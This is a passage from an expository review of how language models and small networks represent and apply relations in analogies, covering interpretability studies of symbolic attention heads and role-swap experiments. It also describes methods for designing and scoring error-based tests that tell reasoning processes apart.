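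| "Author of" extracted but not applied to *1984* | Jane Austen | source perseveration |
| "Author of" extracted but overridden by a stronger association | Big Brother | surface mapping |

Only the relational substitution points to a single row. "Big Brother" could come from a model with no relation or from one in which an association overrode the relation. The two computer models of frontal patients differ in much the same way.

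Theory predicts that failures to extract the relation will mostly produce answers that ignore it, while failures to apply it will more often produce an answer of the right kind, such as the wrong author. Lee and colleagues could have checked this, but they didn't sort their wrong answers by type. The obvious next step is to test whether the errors that a new first pair corrects differ in type from those that patching corrects.

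The closest test of this distinction comes from text classification. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) gave Llama3-8B labeled texts, such as movie reviews marked "positive" or "negative", and identified two sets of attention heads. One set helps the model recognize which labels are available, and the other helps it pick the right label for the text.

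Switching off the top 3% of the first set cut the share of answers that were labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Switching off the top 3% of the second set lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points, but most answers were still labels. Damage to different stages therefore produced recognizably different errors. The comparison with analogy is loose, because learning which texts go with which labels is itself a kind of extraction.

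The one comparable experiment on analogy is less encouraging. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, a vision-language model that lost its strongest relational heads chose at random. If there were a simple link between failure and error, we would expect it to match by appearance instead.

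## How networks come to represent relations apart from the items

To solve an analogy by its relation, a network has to infer the relation from particular items and then use it to produce another item. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* traces both steps in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024.

The problems consist of random tokens. In one, the prompt contains *iac ilege iac* and *ptest yi ptest*, then *ks ixe*, and the model has to supply the next token. Both examples follow an ABA pattern, so the answer is *ks*. Under an ABB pattern, it would be *ixe*. A and B are the roles, and the tokens are their fillers. Nothing in ordinary text connects *ks* with *iac* or *ptest*, so association can't produce the answer. After two examples, the model solved 95% of such problems.

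### An ABA problem, layer by layer

An attention head compares the current token with earlier ones and copies information from those that match best. The circuit depends on the fact that the head can compare one kind of information and copy another.

| Heads | Where they act | What they attend to | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | early layers, at the third item of each example | the earlier item that is identical to it | that item's position in the example, which marks the third item as an A |
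| Symbolic induction heads | middle layers, at the end of the prompt | the third item of each example | the prediction that an A comes next |
| Retrieval heads | late layers, at the end of the prompt | the A item of the unfinished example | the item itself, *ks* |

At the second *iac*, a symbol abstraction head finds the first *iac* because the two tokens are the same. It then copies that the match came first, and mostly leaves out which token it was. The same thing happens at the second *ptest*. Both the second *iac* and the second *ptest* now carry the label A, even though they are different tokens.

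The symbolic induction heads collect these labels and predict another A. That prediction works as a pointer, specifying where to look for the answer without containing it. The retrieval heads follow the pointer to *ks*.

### Changing the role but not the answer

To test this account, the researchers used activation patching with pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect.

| Prompt | Examples | Unfinished example | Correct answer |
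|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ABA | *iac ilege iac*, *ptest yi ptest* | *ks ixe* | *ks* |
| Other rule, ABB | *ilege iac iac*, *yi ptest ptest* | *ixe ks* | *ks* |
| Same rule, tokens swapped | *iac ilege iac*, *ptest yi ptest* | *ixe ks* | *ixe* |

The original and the ABB prompt have the same third items and the same correct answer, but the third items in the examples, *iac* and *ptest*, have role A in the original and role B in the ABB prompt. When the researchers copied a head's activity from the ABB prompt into the original, a head that carried only tokens would therefore have no effect. A head that carried roles should push the answer from *ks* to *ixe*, which is wrong in both prompts. The patching experiments on match-to-sample pictures lacked this safeguard because the correct letter changed along with the patch.

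The score for each patch is

s = (f(c\*)[y\*] − f(c\*)[y]) − (f(c)[y\*] − f(c)[y])

where c is the original prompt, c\* is the same prompt with the patch, y is the original answer (*ks*), y\* is the answer the patch should produce (*ixe*), and f(c)[y] is the raw score that the model gives y. A positive s means that the patch moved the model toward *ixe*.

Patching from the ABB prompt had an effect in early layers at the third item of each example and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. Patching from the prompt with swapped tokens, which changes the answer but not the rule, had an effect in late layers at the end of the prompt. The three-stage account predicts these places and this order.

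The researchers also switched heads off, starting with the highest-scoring ones. For each of the three types, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they switched off random heads, or low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same drop.

### How abstract are the variables?

The outputs of the abstraction and induction heads were more alike for two different tokens in the same role than for the same token in two different roles. The outputs weren't purely abstract, because they kept some information about the token. But a simple decoder trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate on a completely different set, so part of the signal doesn't depend on the tokens.

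It is less clear how far this invariance extends beyond fillers. The symbolic induction heads are almost the same heads that produce function vectors (the two scores correlate at 0.86). Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for a single relation change with the layout of the question, unlike concept vectors. The ABA problems varied the tokens but kept one layout. The circuit has therefore passed a test of invariance across fillers, but it might fail one across formats.

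The researchers found the three stages in all the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models they tested, but not reliably in GPT-2, which did badly at the task. The same stages appeared in letter-string problems and in word problems with antonyms and synonyms. However, the heads that mattered for ABA patterns overlapped much more with those for letter strings than with those for words, where some of the correlations were negative. The models seem to go through the same stages using different parts, rather than having one mechanism for all relations.

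A model can also have the circuit and still fail. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* reports that the three stages are detectable well before accuracy is high. When the prompt had only one example, copying in activity from runs with more examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. This shows that the later stages could use the rule once they had it, so a wrong answer after one example is poor evidence that the circuit is missing. It doesn't show that the model had already worked out the rule, because the copied activity carries information about it.

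### The flip rate

Llama is already trained, so patching can't show why the circuit developed. Li and Webb looked for the cause in the small networks they trained on ABA and ABB patterns. In their task, the network must complete 4 9 with 4 after seeing 7 3 7, and with 9 after seeing 7 3 3.

Their main measure comes from swapping roles inside the network. Let z_ℓ be the network's activity in layer ℓ at the third token of the example, the first point at which the rule is visible. Averaging z_ℓ over many ABA prompts gives e_A,ℓ, and averaging over many ABB prompts gives e_B,ℓ. In the standard version, the two sets of prompts contain the same tokens in both orders, so the tokens cancel out and the difference between the averages reflects the rule. To swap the role in an ABA prompt, Li and Webb make this change in every layer at once:

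z_ℓ ← z_ℓ − e_A,ℓ + e_B,ℓ

For an ABB prompt they do the reverse, leaving the tokens unchanged. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gives exactly the answer the other rule would give. In the first example above, the answer would change from 4 to 9. The flip rate can be high only if the network represents the role similarly across tokens and that representation controls the answer.

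| Training condition | Flip rate | Solved new problems of the familiar kind? |
|---|---|---|
| 200 different training problems | near 0% | no |
| 100,000 different training problems | 100% | yes |
| Vocabulary of 50 tokens | 0% | yes |
| Vocabulary of 100 tokens | 5% | yes |
| Vocabulary of 500 tokens or more | close to 100% | yes |
| Vocabulary of 100 tokens, ten rules instead of two | 95% | yes |
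| Every token can fill either role | 98% | yes |
| Every token has one fixed role | near 0% | yes |

These networks look alike if you check only their accuracy on familiar data, except for the one trained on only 200 problems.

### What accuracy hid

If each token always has the same role in training, a network could learn a shortcut. Suppose 7 is always an A and 3 is always a B. The network could repeat the first of the last two tokens whenever the example ends in an A token, and the second whenever it ends in a B token, without checking whether the third token matches an earlier one. The shortcut and the real rule give the same answer on every problem like those in training, so correct answers on those problems can't show which one the network learned.

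Reversing the tokens' roles shows whether a network has memorized those roles or learned to compare tokens. The example 3 7 3 is still ABA, but it ends in what used to be a B token, so a network that relies on memorized roles now gives the wrong answer, while one that compares tokens is unaffected. This test is in effect a cross-mapping, and the networks trained on fixed roles with only 100 tokens failed it. Those with larger vocabularies may have passed because memorizing the roles of thousands of tokens is harder than learning to compare two of them.

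In the fixed-role experiments, Li and Webb measured near-perfect accuracy on familiar prompts but a flip rate near zero on prompts with reversed roles, which makes the contrast between the two results somewhat less clear. A network that already fails on reversed prompts may not produce the other rule's answer after a swap, whatever it represents on familiar prompts. The errors on reversed prompts are therefore more direct evidence of a shortcut than the flip rate.

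The 98% figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. The training curves for the fixed-role experiments come from networks with 100 tokens, but such networks had a flip rate of only 5% in the vocabulary experiment. Different training lengths might explain the gap, because the flip rate in small vocabularies changes a lot during training.

Networks with 50 or 100 tokens and no fixed roles first reached 95% accuracy without a usable role representation. Li and Webb attribute this early success to simple statistics about the tokens. When training continued far beyond that point, the flip rate rose sharply. With 50 tokens, this rise took about 6.5 times as many training steps as the rise in accuracy. So the same network gave the same correct answers for different reasons early and late in training. Reversing the roles couldn't have revealed this, since no token had a fixed role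 to reverse.

More capacity didn't help either. A tiny two-layer network already had a flip rate of 96% when it first solved the 50-token task, compared with 0% for the standard twelve-layer network. Li and Webb suggest that the tiny network had too little capacity for the statistical solution.

### Do the networks need attention?

Language models are transformers, networks built around attention heads. Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that might help it represent roles, such as the separation between the information a head compares and the information it copies. The flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher in every variant.

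They then tried a plain multilayer network, which has no attention and receives all the tokens at once. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs and, like the transformer's, fell as more tokens had fixed roles. The plain network needed about 40,000 steps to learn the task, twice as many as the transformer. Varied training data thus seems to matter more than the network's design.

The two flip rates are hard to compare because the swaps may change different things. In the transformer, the swap affects only the third token, and information can't flow back to it from the last two, so Li and Webb can only be changing a signal about the example. The plain network keeps no separate activity for each token, so they had to add the difference to its entire hidden state. In later layers, that difference might include an instruction such as "repeat the first of the last two tokens". The result shows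 that a rule signal controls the plain network's answer, but not that the network labels the third token as an A or a B. Li and Webb say it is still an open question how the plain network implements its solution.

A second task gave similar results. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network has to answer "tall", and the swap exchanges the signals that connect each name with its attribute. When arbitrary tokens replaced the names and attributes, both kinds of network had a flip rate of 100%. The rate dropped to 44% in transformers when each token could serve only as a name or only as an attribute.

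### Analogy as a step between two sets

ABA patterns involve only sameness, which a network can detect by comparing two tokens. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied analogies in which the correspondence depends on several connected relations, as when the sun corresponds to the nucleus of an atom.

The researchers made up 20 entities and divided them into two sets of ten. In the first set, each entity has a relation to every other. The second set has the same pattern of relations, so if relation r leads from entity 1 to entity 2, it also leads from the counterpart of 1 to the counterpart of 2. A small transformer learned these facts along with 90% of the correspondences, each in the form "entity, f, counterpart", where f is a special symbol. The researchers then tested whether it could supply the counterpart in correspondences left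 out of training.

The network first memorized the facts, then learned to chain two relations together, and only later succeeded at the analogies. By then, a single step led from each entity to its counterpart:

t ≈ s + f

where s, t and f are the lists of numbers for the entity, its counterpart and the symbol. This is close to the parallelogram model, with f in place of the difference between A and B.

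To follow the process, the researchers measured how far apart the counterparts were. If h_i is the list of numbers for entity i, and A_ij is 1 when i and j are counterparts and 0 otherwise, the Dirichlet energy is

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

The energy fell before the analogies succeeded. Low energy alone shows that counterparts are close together, but not that the same step connects every pair. The researchers therefore also measured how closely the direction of t − s matched that of f, and this similarity rose along with success.

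The network learned the analogies only under some conditions. It failed when there were only 100 different relations, perhaps because the entities' roles were then too hard to tell apart. With 1,000 relations, it learned the analogies but lost them as training continued, whereas longer training had the opposite effect on Li and Webb's networks. Widening the network improved results up to a point and then worsened them. With ten correspondences and 10% held out, the default test contains just one analogy per run, but the effect also appeared in versions with 100 entities, so it isn't an artifact of the small test.

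### The same step in a pretrained model

To look for the mechanism in language models, Minegishi and colleagues wrote a small version of the task as a prompt. In its simplest form, the prompt is `1a2, 1b3. 6a4, 6b7. 1~6, 3~`. Relation b leads from 1 to 3 and from 6 to 7, so the answer is 7. The table shows the probability that Gemma-2 2B, a small model from 2024, assigned to three possible answers under different notations.

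| Notation | 7 (correct) | 6 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities in brackets, relations *a* and *b* | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Entities in brackets, longer codes for relations | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| No brackets | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

The most likely wrong answer, 6, is the counterpart the prompt has just given for 1, so repeating it would be source perseveration. Choosing 4 would be relational substitution, because it follows relation a instead of b. When the notation became less helpful, the model shifted toward copying and hardly at all toward the wrong relation. These are single prompts, so the pattern is only suggestive, but a change in notation can easily make a model that finds the correspondence look like one that copies.

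With the bracketed prompt, the energy fell in the later layers while the probability of the correct answer rose. The researchers saw similar trends in a Llama model and on ordinary word analogies. They acknowledge that most of this evidence is correlational, since they did not change the step and check whether the answer changed.

### Transfer through resemblance

A network can also extend what it has learned to a new case without representing the relation separately. *Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) proves this for a simplified transformer. In the paper's example, the network learns that pikas have feathers, finches have feathers and pikas are birds (pikas are actually mammals), and it infers that finches are birds. Learning the shared property makes the internal features of "pika" and "finch" almost identical, so whatever the network then learns about one applies to the other.

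If the network learns that pikas and finches share a property before it learns that pikas are birds, it concludes that finches are birds too. If it learns these facts in the reverse order, it can fit all of them and still fail to draw that conclusion. Experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters broadly agreed with the theory.

In Gentner's terms, this is transfer by shared attributes. It gives correct answers when similar items have similar roles, and it should give surface mappings when they don't. Both this mechanism and the learned step bring related items closer together, so you can't tell from closeness which one a network uses.

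### Do embeddings mirror common analogies?

The step between sets makes a prediction that researchers can check in ordinary language models. If t = s + f for every pair, then the difference between any two items in one set equals the difference between their counterparts in the other:

t₂ − t₁ = s₂ − s₁

In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) measured such differences, which they call moves. They computed a vector for each concept by averaging a model's activity over texts that express it and subtracting the average over texts that don't. The move from "icy water" to "boiling water" is the difference between those two concepts' vectors, and its counterpart is the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. None of the texts about water mentioned a numerical temperature.

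In Gemma-2 2B, corresponding moves were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07 (identical directions would score 1). So these vectors aren't arranged as two parallel copies separated by a single step. But the model wasn't asked to make a comparison, and a model might still construct such a step when it is asked to make one.

The two domains did share something less direct, the pattern of which moves resemble each other. Cowley and colleagues compared every pair of moves within each domain, then tested whether pairs that were similar in one domain were also similar in the other. The rank correlation was 0.62. Randomly reassigning the temperatures gave an average of 0.31, which is above zero because moves that share an endpoint resemble each other under any pairing. Temperature also passed this test at every layer they tried in two larger models, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B.

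Three common metaphors gave similar results: arguments as war, ideas as food, and importance as size. The result for "ideas as food" was the least robust. It passed at only two of four layers in OLMo, and at one layer of Gemma it lost significance when the researchers removed a single weak pair of concepts.

Cowley and colleagues got their weakest results from the comparison most like a textbook analogy. They matched professions role by role, so that doctor, patient and clinic corresponded to lawyer, client and law firm. The correlations were high (0.77 to 0.92), but mismatched roles scored nearly as well, and only two of the ten pairs of professions beat random reassignment. The professions were already close together in the model, which may have hidden the relational pattern, and six roles leave few ways to reassign them. Still, the clearest results come from scales and familiar metaphors,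 not from roles that different people or things can fill.

### Measured against the three tests

The studies count quite different things as success, and they differ in how many of the three tests for an abstract relation they cover.

| Study | Same across fillers? | Works on new fillers? | Does changing it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* | largely, with some trace of the token | yes, on arbitrary tokens | yes |
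| Li and Webb, networks with varied training | yes | yes, including reversed roles | yes |
| Minegishi and colleagues | yes, one step for all pairs | on unseen pairings of familiar entities | not tested |
| Xu and colleagues | no separate relation, since the items themselves become alike | yes, if the items share a property | not tested by intervention |
| Cowley and colleagues | only the pattern of differences | not tested, as there is no problem to solve | not tested |

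Only the studies of ABA and ABB patterns cover all three tests, and sameness is about the simplest relation there is. Relations such as "author of" and "next letter" require knowledge that comparing two tokens can't provide.

### From toy networks to large models

Li and Webb's networks reproduced only the first stage of Llama's circuit. They developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the later kinds, and applied the rule by gradually rotating the information about the last two tokens until the right one could become the output. In layers 0 to 4, a probe trained to pick out the correct token under one rule kept tracking that token's role when the rule changed. From layer 7 on, it tracked the correct answer instead. Li and Webb suspect that networks need more varied rules, and more uncertainty about which one applies, to develop the other heads. Toy networks may therefore be a better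 guide to how models find a relation than to how they apply it.

The general lesson about training data probably applies to large models better than the details of the circuit do. Words in ordinary text tend to fill some roles more than others. Doctors usually treat patients, for example, but they also fall ill and become patients themselves. By analogy with the partly fixed tokens, a large model might represent the roles in "treats" separately from their usual fillers, or it might rely on the usual fillers because they are so often right. The two possibilities predict different answers only when the usual roles are reversed, as when a patient treats a doctor.

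## Designing and scoring an error test that separates mechanisms

Researchers who study animals have long needed cases like the patient who treats a doctor, in which rival processes give different answers. *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (Taylor, Bastos and colleagues, 2022) describes a many-to-one mapping problem, in which several cognitive processes can produce the same behavior. It calls for more "signature testing", which looks for the errors, biases and other patterns that a particular process would produce, and less "success testing", which mainly checks whether an animal or machine can solve the problem. In a 2015 conference talk, *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence*, Taylor blamed success testing for a century of debate with little progress.

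A signature can rule out some explanations without leaving only one. In *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?*, a study of New Caledonian crows, the birds dropped stones into a tube, which collapsed a platform and released food. A bird that understood why this works should prefer heavy stones, but the crows ignored weight. Several explanations remained. The crows may have been using the stone to reach further and let go when it proved too short. They may have learned that touching the platform with their beaks brings food, and extended this to touching it with other objects. Or they may have understood that contact makes the platform collapse, although other research counts against that.

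In animal research, as in research on analogy, association is the usual alternative to explanations based on reasoning. *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* argues that a powerful form of associative learning can explain success on standard tests of causal reasoning, and that researchers should therefore consider more hypotheses and study errors, biases and limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* adds that association shouldn't be the default explanation, and that an animal may use both association and more complex reasoning. An analogy test should likewise evaluate surface mapping on equal terms with the other processes, and allow for solvers who mix them.

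### One lure for each process

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* recommends that designers define the ability they want to measure and state how behavior should change when they alter the task. For an analogy test, they can start by listing the rival processes and the wrong answer each would produce. An invented example of a test problem is "thermometer is to temperature as ruler is to ?"

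| Option | How a solver might reach it |
|---|---|
| length | correct: find what a ruler measures |
| pencil | surface process: choose something that goes with a ruler |
| temperature | copying: repeat the end of the source |
| weight | relational process: look for something that instruments measure, but lose track of which instrument |

Each process has exactly one lure, because if two of the three lures were associated with "ruler", two-thirds of a random guesser's errors would look like surface mappings.

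"Temperature" is also something that instruments measure, so a solver who has only half the relation could choose it too. The designer can check for this by changing the source to "scale is to weight" and keeping the same four options. "Weight" is now the copy, and "temperature" is the lure for the relational process. A solver who copies will switch from "temperature" to "weight", while a solver who likes the word "temperature" will keep choosing it. A solver with half the relation has no reason to prefer whichever word is in the source.

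Test designers can overlook a rival explanation. Melanie Mitchell gives an example from a study of babies in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Six-month-olds watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and then mostly reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that babies prefer helpful characters. Another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the scenes with the helper. None of the original control experiments had tested the effect of the bounce. When the climber bounced in both kinds of scene, the babies showed no preference. The first team disputed that result, but in 2024 a much larger study in 37 laboratories also found no preference for the helper.

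### Association and knowledge

In the ruler problem, "pencil" has the wrong kind of relation to "ruler" and probably a stronger association with it than "weight" does. To separate these two differences, the designer can replace "pencil" with a weaker associate, such as "envelope", and change nothing else. A surface process should then produce fewer errors of this kind, while guessing should produce as many as before.

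If "ruler" brought "length" to mind more readily than "pencil", a surface process would answer correctly, leaving no error to study. About half the problems should therefore have a lure with a stronger association than the correct answer, as in Morrison and colleagues' test for patients. People can rate the associations. To measure a model's associations, the tester can show it "ruler" and the four options, without the source, and count how often it picks each one. The tester should measure each model separately, because its associations may differ from people's.

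A solver who doesn't know what a ruler measures can't get the problem right except by luck or association, so the test also needs a separate question for each relation: "What does a thermometer measure?" and "What does a ruler measure?" People should answer these after the analogies, since naming a relation can help them use it, and models should answer them in a new conversation.

*ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026) shows what an error profile looks like when this knowledge is missing. Haj Ahmed and Grissom gave 14 open models short scenarios in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese and asked which of four proverbs fit each one. In a Japanese example, a teacher checks exam papers twice before handing them out, and the answer is "Tap the stone bridge before crossing." Every problem had three lures. The near-match was the proverb from a different theme that a computer measure rated most similar to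 the correct one. Another lure shared the correct proverb's theme, and the third came from a random theme. The table gives the percentage of errors on each.

| Language | Near-match | Same theme | Random theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 34.4 | 31.2 | 26.9 |
| Japanese | 34.2 | 35.8 | 30.1 |
| Amharic | 32.9 | 34.7 | 32.4 |

In Amharic, the models averaged 30% correct, where guessing would give 25%, and their errors were spread almost evenly over the lures. Haj Ahmed and Grissom attribute this to poor knowledge of the language rather than poor reasoning. Without the knowledge check, a researcher might instead have concluded that the models had no preference between surface and relational answers.

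The differences are small even in Arabic, where the percentages don't add up to 100, but these are averages over 14 models, and individual models differ a lot. When Gemma 3 27B, the most accurate model in Arabic, made an error, it chose the near-match more often than the random proverb, by 16 percentage points. The smallest Gemma model spread its errors about evenly across the wrong answers.

### Open answers and fixed codes

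Multiple-choice options can create errors that solvers would never make on their own. Few people would think of "weight" if they saw the ruler problem without options, and a list that leaves out "inches" prevents anyone from choosing it. The designer can give a version without options to one group of people, or to a model in separate conversations, and then build lures from the most common wrong answers. If hardly anyone produces "weight" without seeing it, the multiple-choice version may exaggerate relational substitution.

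Coders should fix the coding scheme for open answers before they see the data. Otherwise, they may settle each doubtful case in favor of the theory they expect to be right. They have to decide whether "distance" is correct, whether "inches" counts as correct or as part of the relation, and whether "king", which comes from the other meaning of "ruler", is a surface mapping. The shifting codes in the strategy study of doctors and dolphins show how easily such cases can be coded either way. Two coders who don't know which solver wrote an answer should classify it independently.

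### New fillers

An error test needs more than one set of fillers per relation. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked people and language models about everyday causes and effects. One problem read: "The coffee is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The coffee gets ___", with "warmer" and "colder" as options. People correctly chose "colder" 79% of the time. When the problem used a stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% did, although a stew on a table also cools. Whether people appear to understand the situation therefore depends on which version the test uses.

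The test therefore needs versions of the ruler problem with different fillers, such as "thermometer is to temperature as compass is to ?", where "direction" is the answer and "map" is the surface lure. If the error profile changes a lot between sets of fillers, it reflects the words more than the solver. Some sets should also put fillers in unusual roles, as in the reversed-role test that showed Li and Webb's networks had memorized roles.

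Each problem should appear several times, with the options in a different order each time. The smallest model that Haj Ahmed and Grissom tested chose option D 90% of the time. If the surface lure had always been option D, the model would have seemed to match almost entirely by association.

### An intervention

Even a profile that stays the same with new fillers is only a correlation between problems and answers. When researchers can access a model's internal activity, they can use activation patching to check whether the supposed relation controls the answer.

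For example, the model could receive "thermometer is to temperature as speedometer is to ?", where the answer is "speed". The researchers would copy in activity from a second prompt, "thermometer is to nurse as compass is to ?", where the relation is "used by" and the answer is "sailor". If the copied activity carries the relation, the model should answer "driver", which is wrong in both prompts. If it carries the second prompt's answer, the model should say "sailor". If it has no effect, the model should still say "speed". The result also has to hold for other instruments and users.

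The same patch can help explain errors. Suppose a model answers "pencil" to the ruler problem. Copying in "what it measures" from a compass problem might change the answer to "length", which would suggest that the model lacked a usable relation but could apply one when given it. Copying in "used by" should not produce "length". If it did, the patch would have changed the answer without supplying the right relation.

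Outside researchers can't patch activations in most closed models. They can still change the source of the analogy and see whether the answer changes, but this is weaker evidence because a new prompt changes the words as well as the relation.

### Comparing processes by likelihood

Counting each type of error can reveal differences between models with the same accuracy. Suppose models X and Y each get 70 of 100 problems right. X's 30 errors are 24 surface mappings, 3 copies and 3 wrong relations, while Y's are 8 surface mappings, 6 copies and 16 wrong relations.

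Each rival process has to predict how often an error will fall into each class. Here, the surface process predicts shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the relational process predicts 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and guessing predicts one-third for each. If n_k is the number of errors in class k and p_k is the predicted share, the log-likelihood is

ln L = Σ n_k ln p_k

For X under the surface process, this is 24 ln 0.8 + 3 ln 0.1 + 3 ln 0.1 = −19.2. Values closer to zero mean a better fit.

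| Model | Errors (surface/copy/relation) | Surface process | Relational process | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 24/3/3 | −19.2 | −45.0 | −33.0 |
| Y | 8/6/16 | −52.4 | −30.7 | −33.0 |

X clearly fits the surface process. X's errors are about a million times more probable under that process than under guessing, a difference of 13.8 in natural-log likelihood.

Of the single processes, the relational one fits Y's errors best, but it scores only about 2.3 units above guessing, a ratio of roughly 10 to 1. A mixture in which one error in ten comes from the surface process fits slightly better (−30.3). Y's errors are good evidence against a pure surface process and modest evidence for the relational one.

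Even that modest lead depends on the predicted shares. If the relational process had predicted 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, its log-likelihood for Y would have been −35.8, and guessing would have fit better by 2.8 units. The designer therefore has to fix the shares in advance, and should have a reason for them. One way to get them is to make a solver use each process. A model told to choose whatever goes best with "ruler" shows how a surface process would divide its choices, and a model told to choose something that instruments measure shows how a process that uses only half the relation would divide them. The designer then has to leave out choices of the correct answer and scale the remaining shares to add up to one.

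The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If Y's 30 errors came from ten problems, each repeated with three sets of fillers that always drew the same kind of error, they would provide only about as much evidence as ten independent errors. The lead would then shrink from 2.3 units to about 0.8.

A similar calculation gives the number of errors a test needs. If the surface process produced the errors, each one adds an average of 0.46 units to that process's lead over guessing, so reaching a ratio of 100 to 1 takes about 10 errors. If the relational process produced them, each error adds only 0.15 units on average, and reaching the same ratio takes about 31.

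### Do two solvers fail on the same problems?

Researchers often want to compare solvers directly, without specifying a process. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of this kind, called error consistency, for people and image-recognition networks. It uses Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two solvers agree on a problem if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, their expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Kappa compares their observed agreement with this expected value. It is 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they fail on exactly the same problems.

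For X and Y, the expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If they share 20 of their 30 errors, they agree on 80 problems, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.52.

The measure records every response only as right or wrong, so it ignores which wrong answer each solver gave. This keeps it simple and lets it work with any number of options, but it discards the most useful information in an analogy test. If X and Y failed on the same 30 problems, their kappa would be 1, even though X mostly chose surface lures and Y mostly chose wrong relations. They could have chosen the same kind of lure on at most 14 of those problems. A second kappa, calculated from the kind of lure each chose on the problems both got wrong, would be at most 0.25.

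When Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency in networks that are now old, the networks' errors agreed with one another more than people's errors did. On two kinds of altered image, the agreement between the networks' errors and people's was close to zero. The researchers consider similar errors necessary for a similar strategy but not sufficient, since different strategies can produce the same output, as two sorting programs do. Similar errors may not be necessary, though, because two solvers could use the same process and still fail on different problems if their errors were random slips.

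### Do they choose the same wrong answer?

Haj Ahmed and Grissom measure how much models converge on the same wrong answer, which kappa does not capture. For each problem, they take all the models that got it wrong and calculate the share that chose the most popular lure. They then average these shares over problems to get the convergence score. A score of 1 means that, on each problem, all the models that erred chose the same lure. The researchers compare the scores with 0.33, the share each of the three lures would get if the errors were spread evenly.

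That baseline is too low. If only one model gets a problem wrong, the score is 1 whichever lure the model chose. If two models guess among the lures, the average score is 0.67, because the most popular lure always gets at least half the choices. The table compares the published scores with the scores expected from guessing, given the typical number of models that got a problem wrong.

| Language | Models wrong on a typical problem | Convergence score | Expected from guessing |
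|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 6 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Japanese | 4 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Amharic | 10 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The true baselines are probably somewhat higher, because fewer models than usual answered some problems wrong. So the Japanese and Amharic scores are weak evidence that the models share a weakness. A shared preference for one answer position could also raise the score, and position bias in Amharic was strong even in large models. Only the Arabic score is clearly above the new baseline, and testing even that score fairly would mean shuffling each model's wrong answers and recalculating the score many times.

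### Comparing whole distributions with children's

Neither of these scores uses all the choices a solver makes. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compares the full distribution of answers from children and vision-language models. The children's data come from 1,547 participants aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany, and cover six tasks, including picture matrices, vocabulary and arithmetic. Each model answered every question at least ten times, with the options in a different order each time.

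The children saw harder questions if they did well, so the researchers grouped them by estimated ability and compared each model with one group at a time. If d_i is the share of children who chose option i and m_i is the model's share, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

D = Σ d_i ln(d_i / m_i)

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the model gives less weight to answers that children choose.

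In arithmetic, sentence understanding and questions about other people's beliefs, the smallest models were closest to the least able children, and larger models were closer to abler ones. But for matrices, how well a model matched children depended on the particular model, and for most models the match hardly changed with the children's ability.

Small models and less able children can look similar simply because they are equally accurate, since the divergence includes correct answers. A model that guesses will also resemble a child who guesses. To compare errors alone, researchers would have to leave out the correct answers and rescale the rest.

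Rare answers also have a large effect. To avoid dividing by zero, Tan and colleagues add 10⁻¹² to each share. If 10% of children choose a lure and a model never does in ten runs, that lure alone adds about 2.5 to the divergence. If the model had chosen it once, the lure would have added nothing. A single answer in ten runs can therefore outweigh everything else in the comparison, so such a test needs more runs or a larger added constant.

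### Strong models make too few errors

The best models answer every item correctly on many of these tests, including the object and relation pictures, so they have no error profile. Tan and colleagues had this problem with arithmetic, where GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every retained question correctly. Error consistency has the same limitation, because it can only be measured for solvers that are neither perfect nor at chance.

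The errors needed to separate the relational process from guessing can be collected by using more problems. A model with 97% accuracy would need about 1,000 problems to make the required 31 errors. Harder problems produce errors faster, but they may also measure something different. If a model solves the ruler problem perfectly and fails only when a problem combines four relations, its errors show how it handles overload and may be little evidence of how it solved the ruler problem.

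If a model's raw scores are available, a better option is to look at the score it gave each lure when it answered correctly. Studdiford and Lupyan used the difference between the scores of the right and wrong options, which gave them a graded result for every problem. A model that always answers "length" might still score "pencil" far above "weight". But the runner-up may not be the answer the model would give if it failed, so testers should check this on problems the model sometimes gets wrong.

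### Written reasoning changes the route

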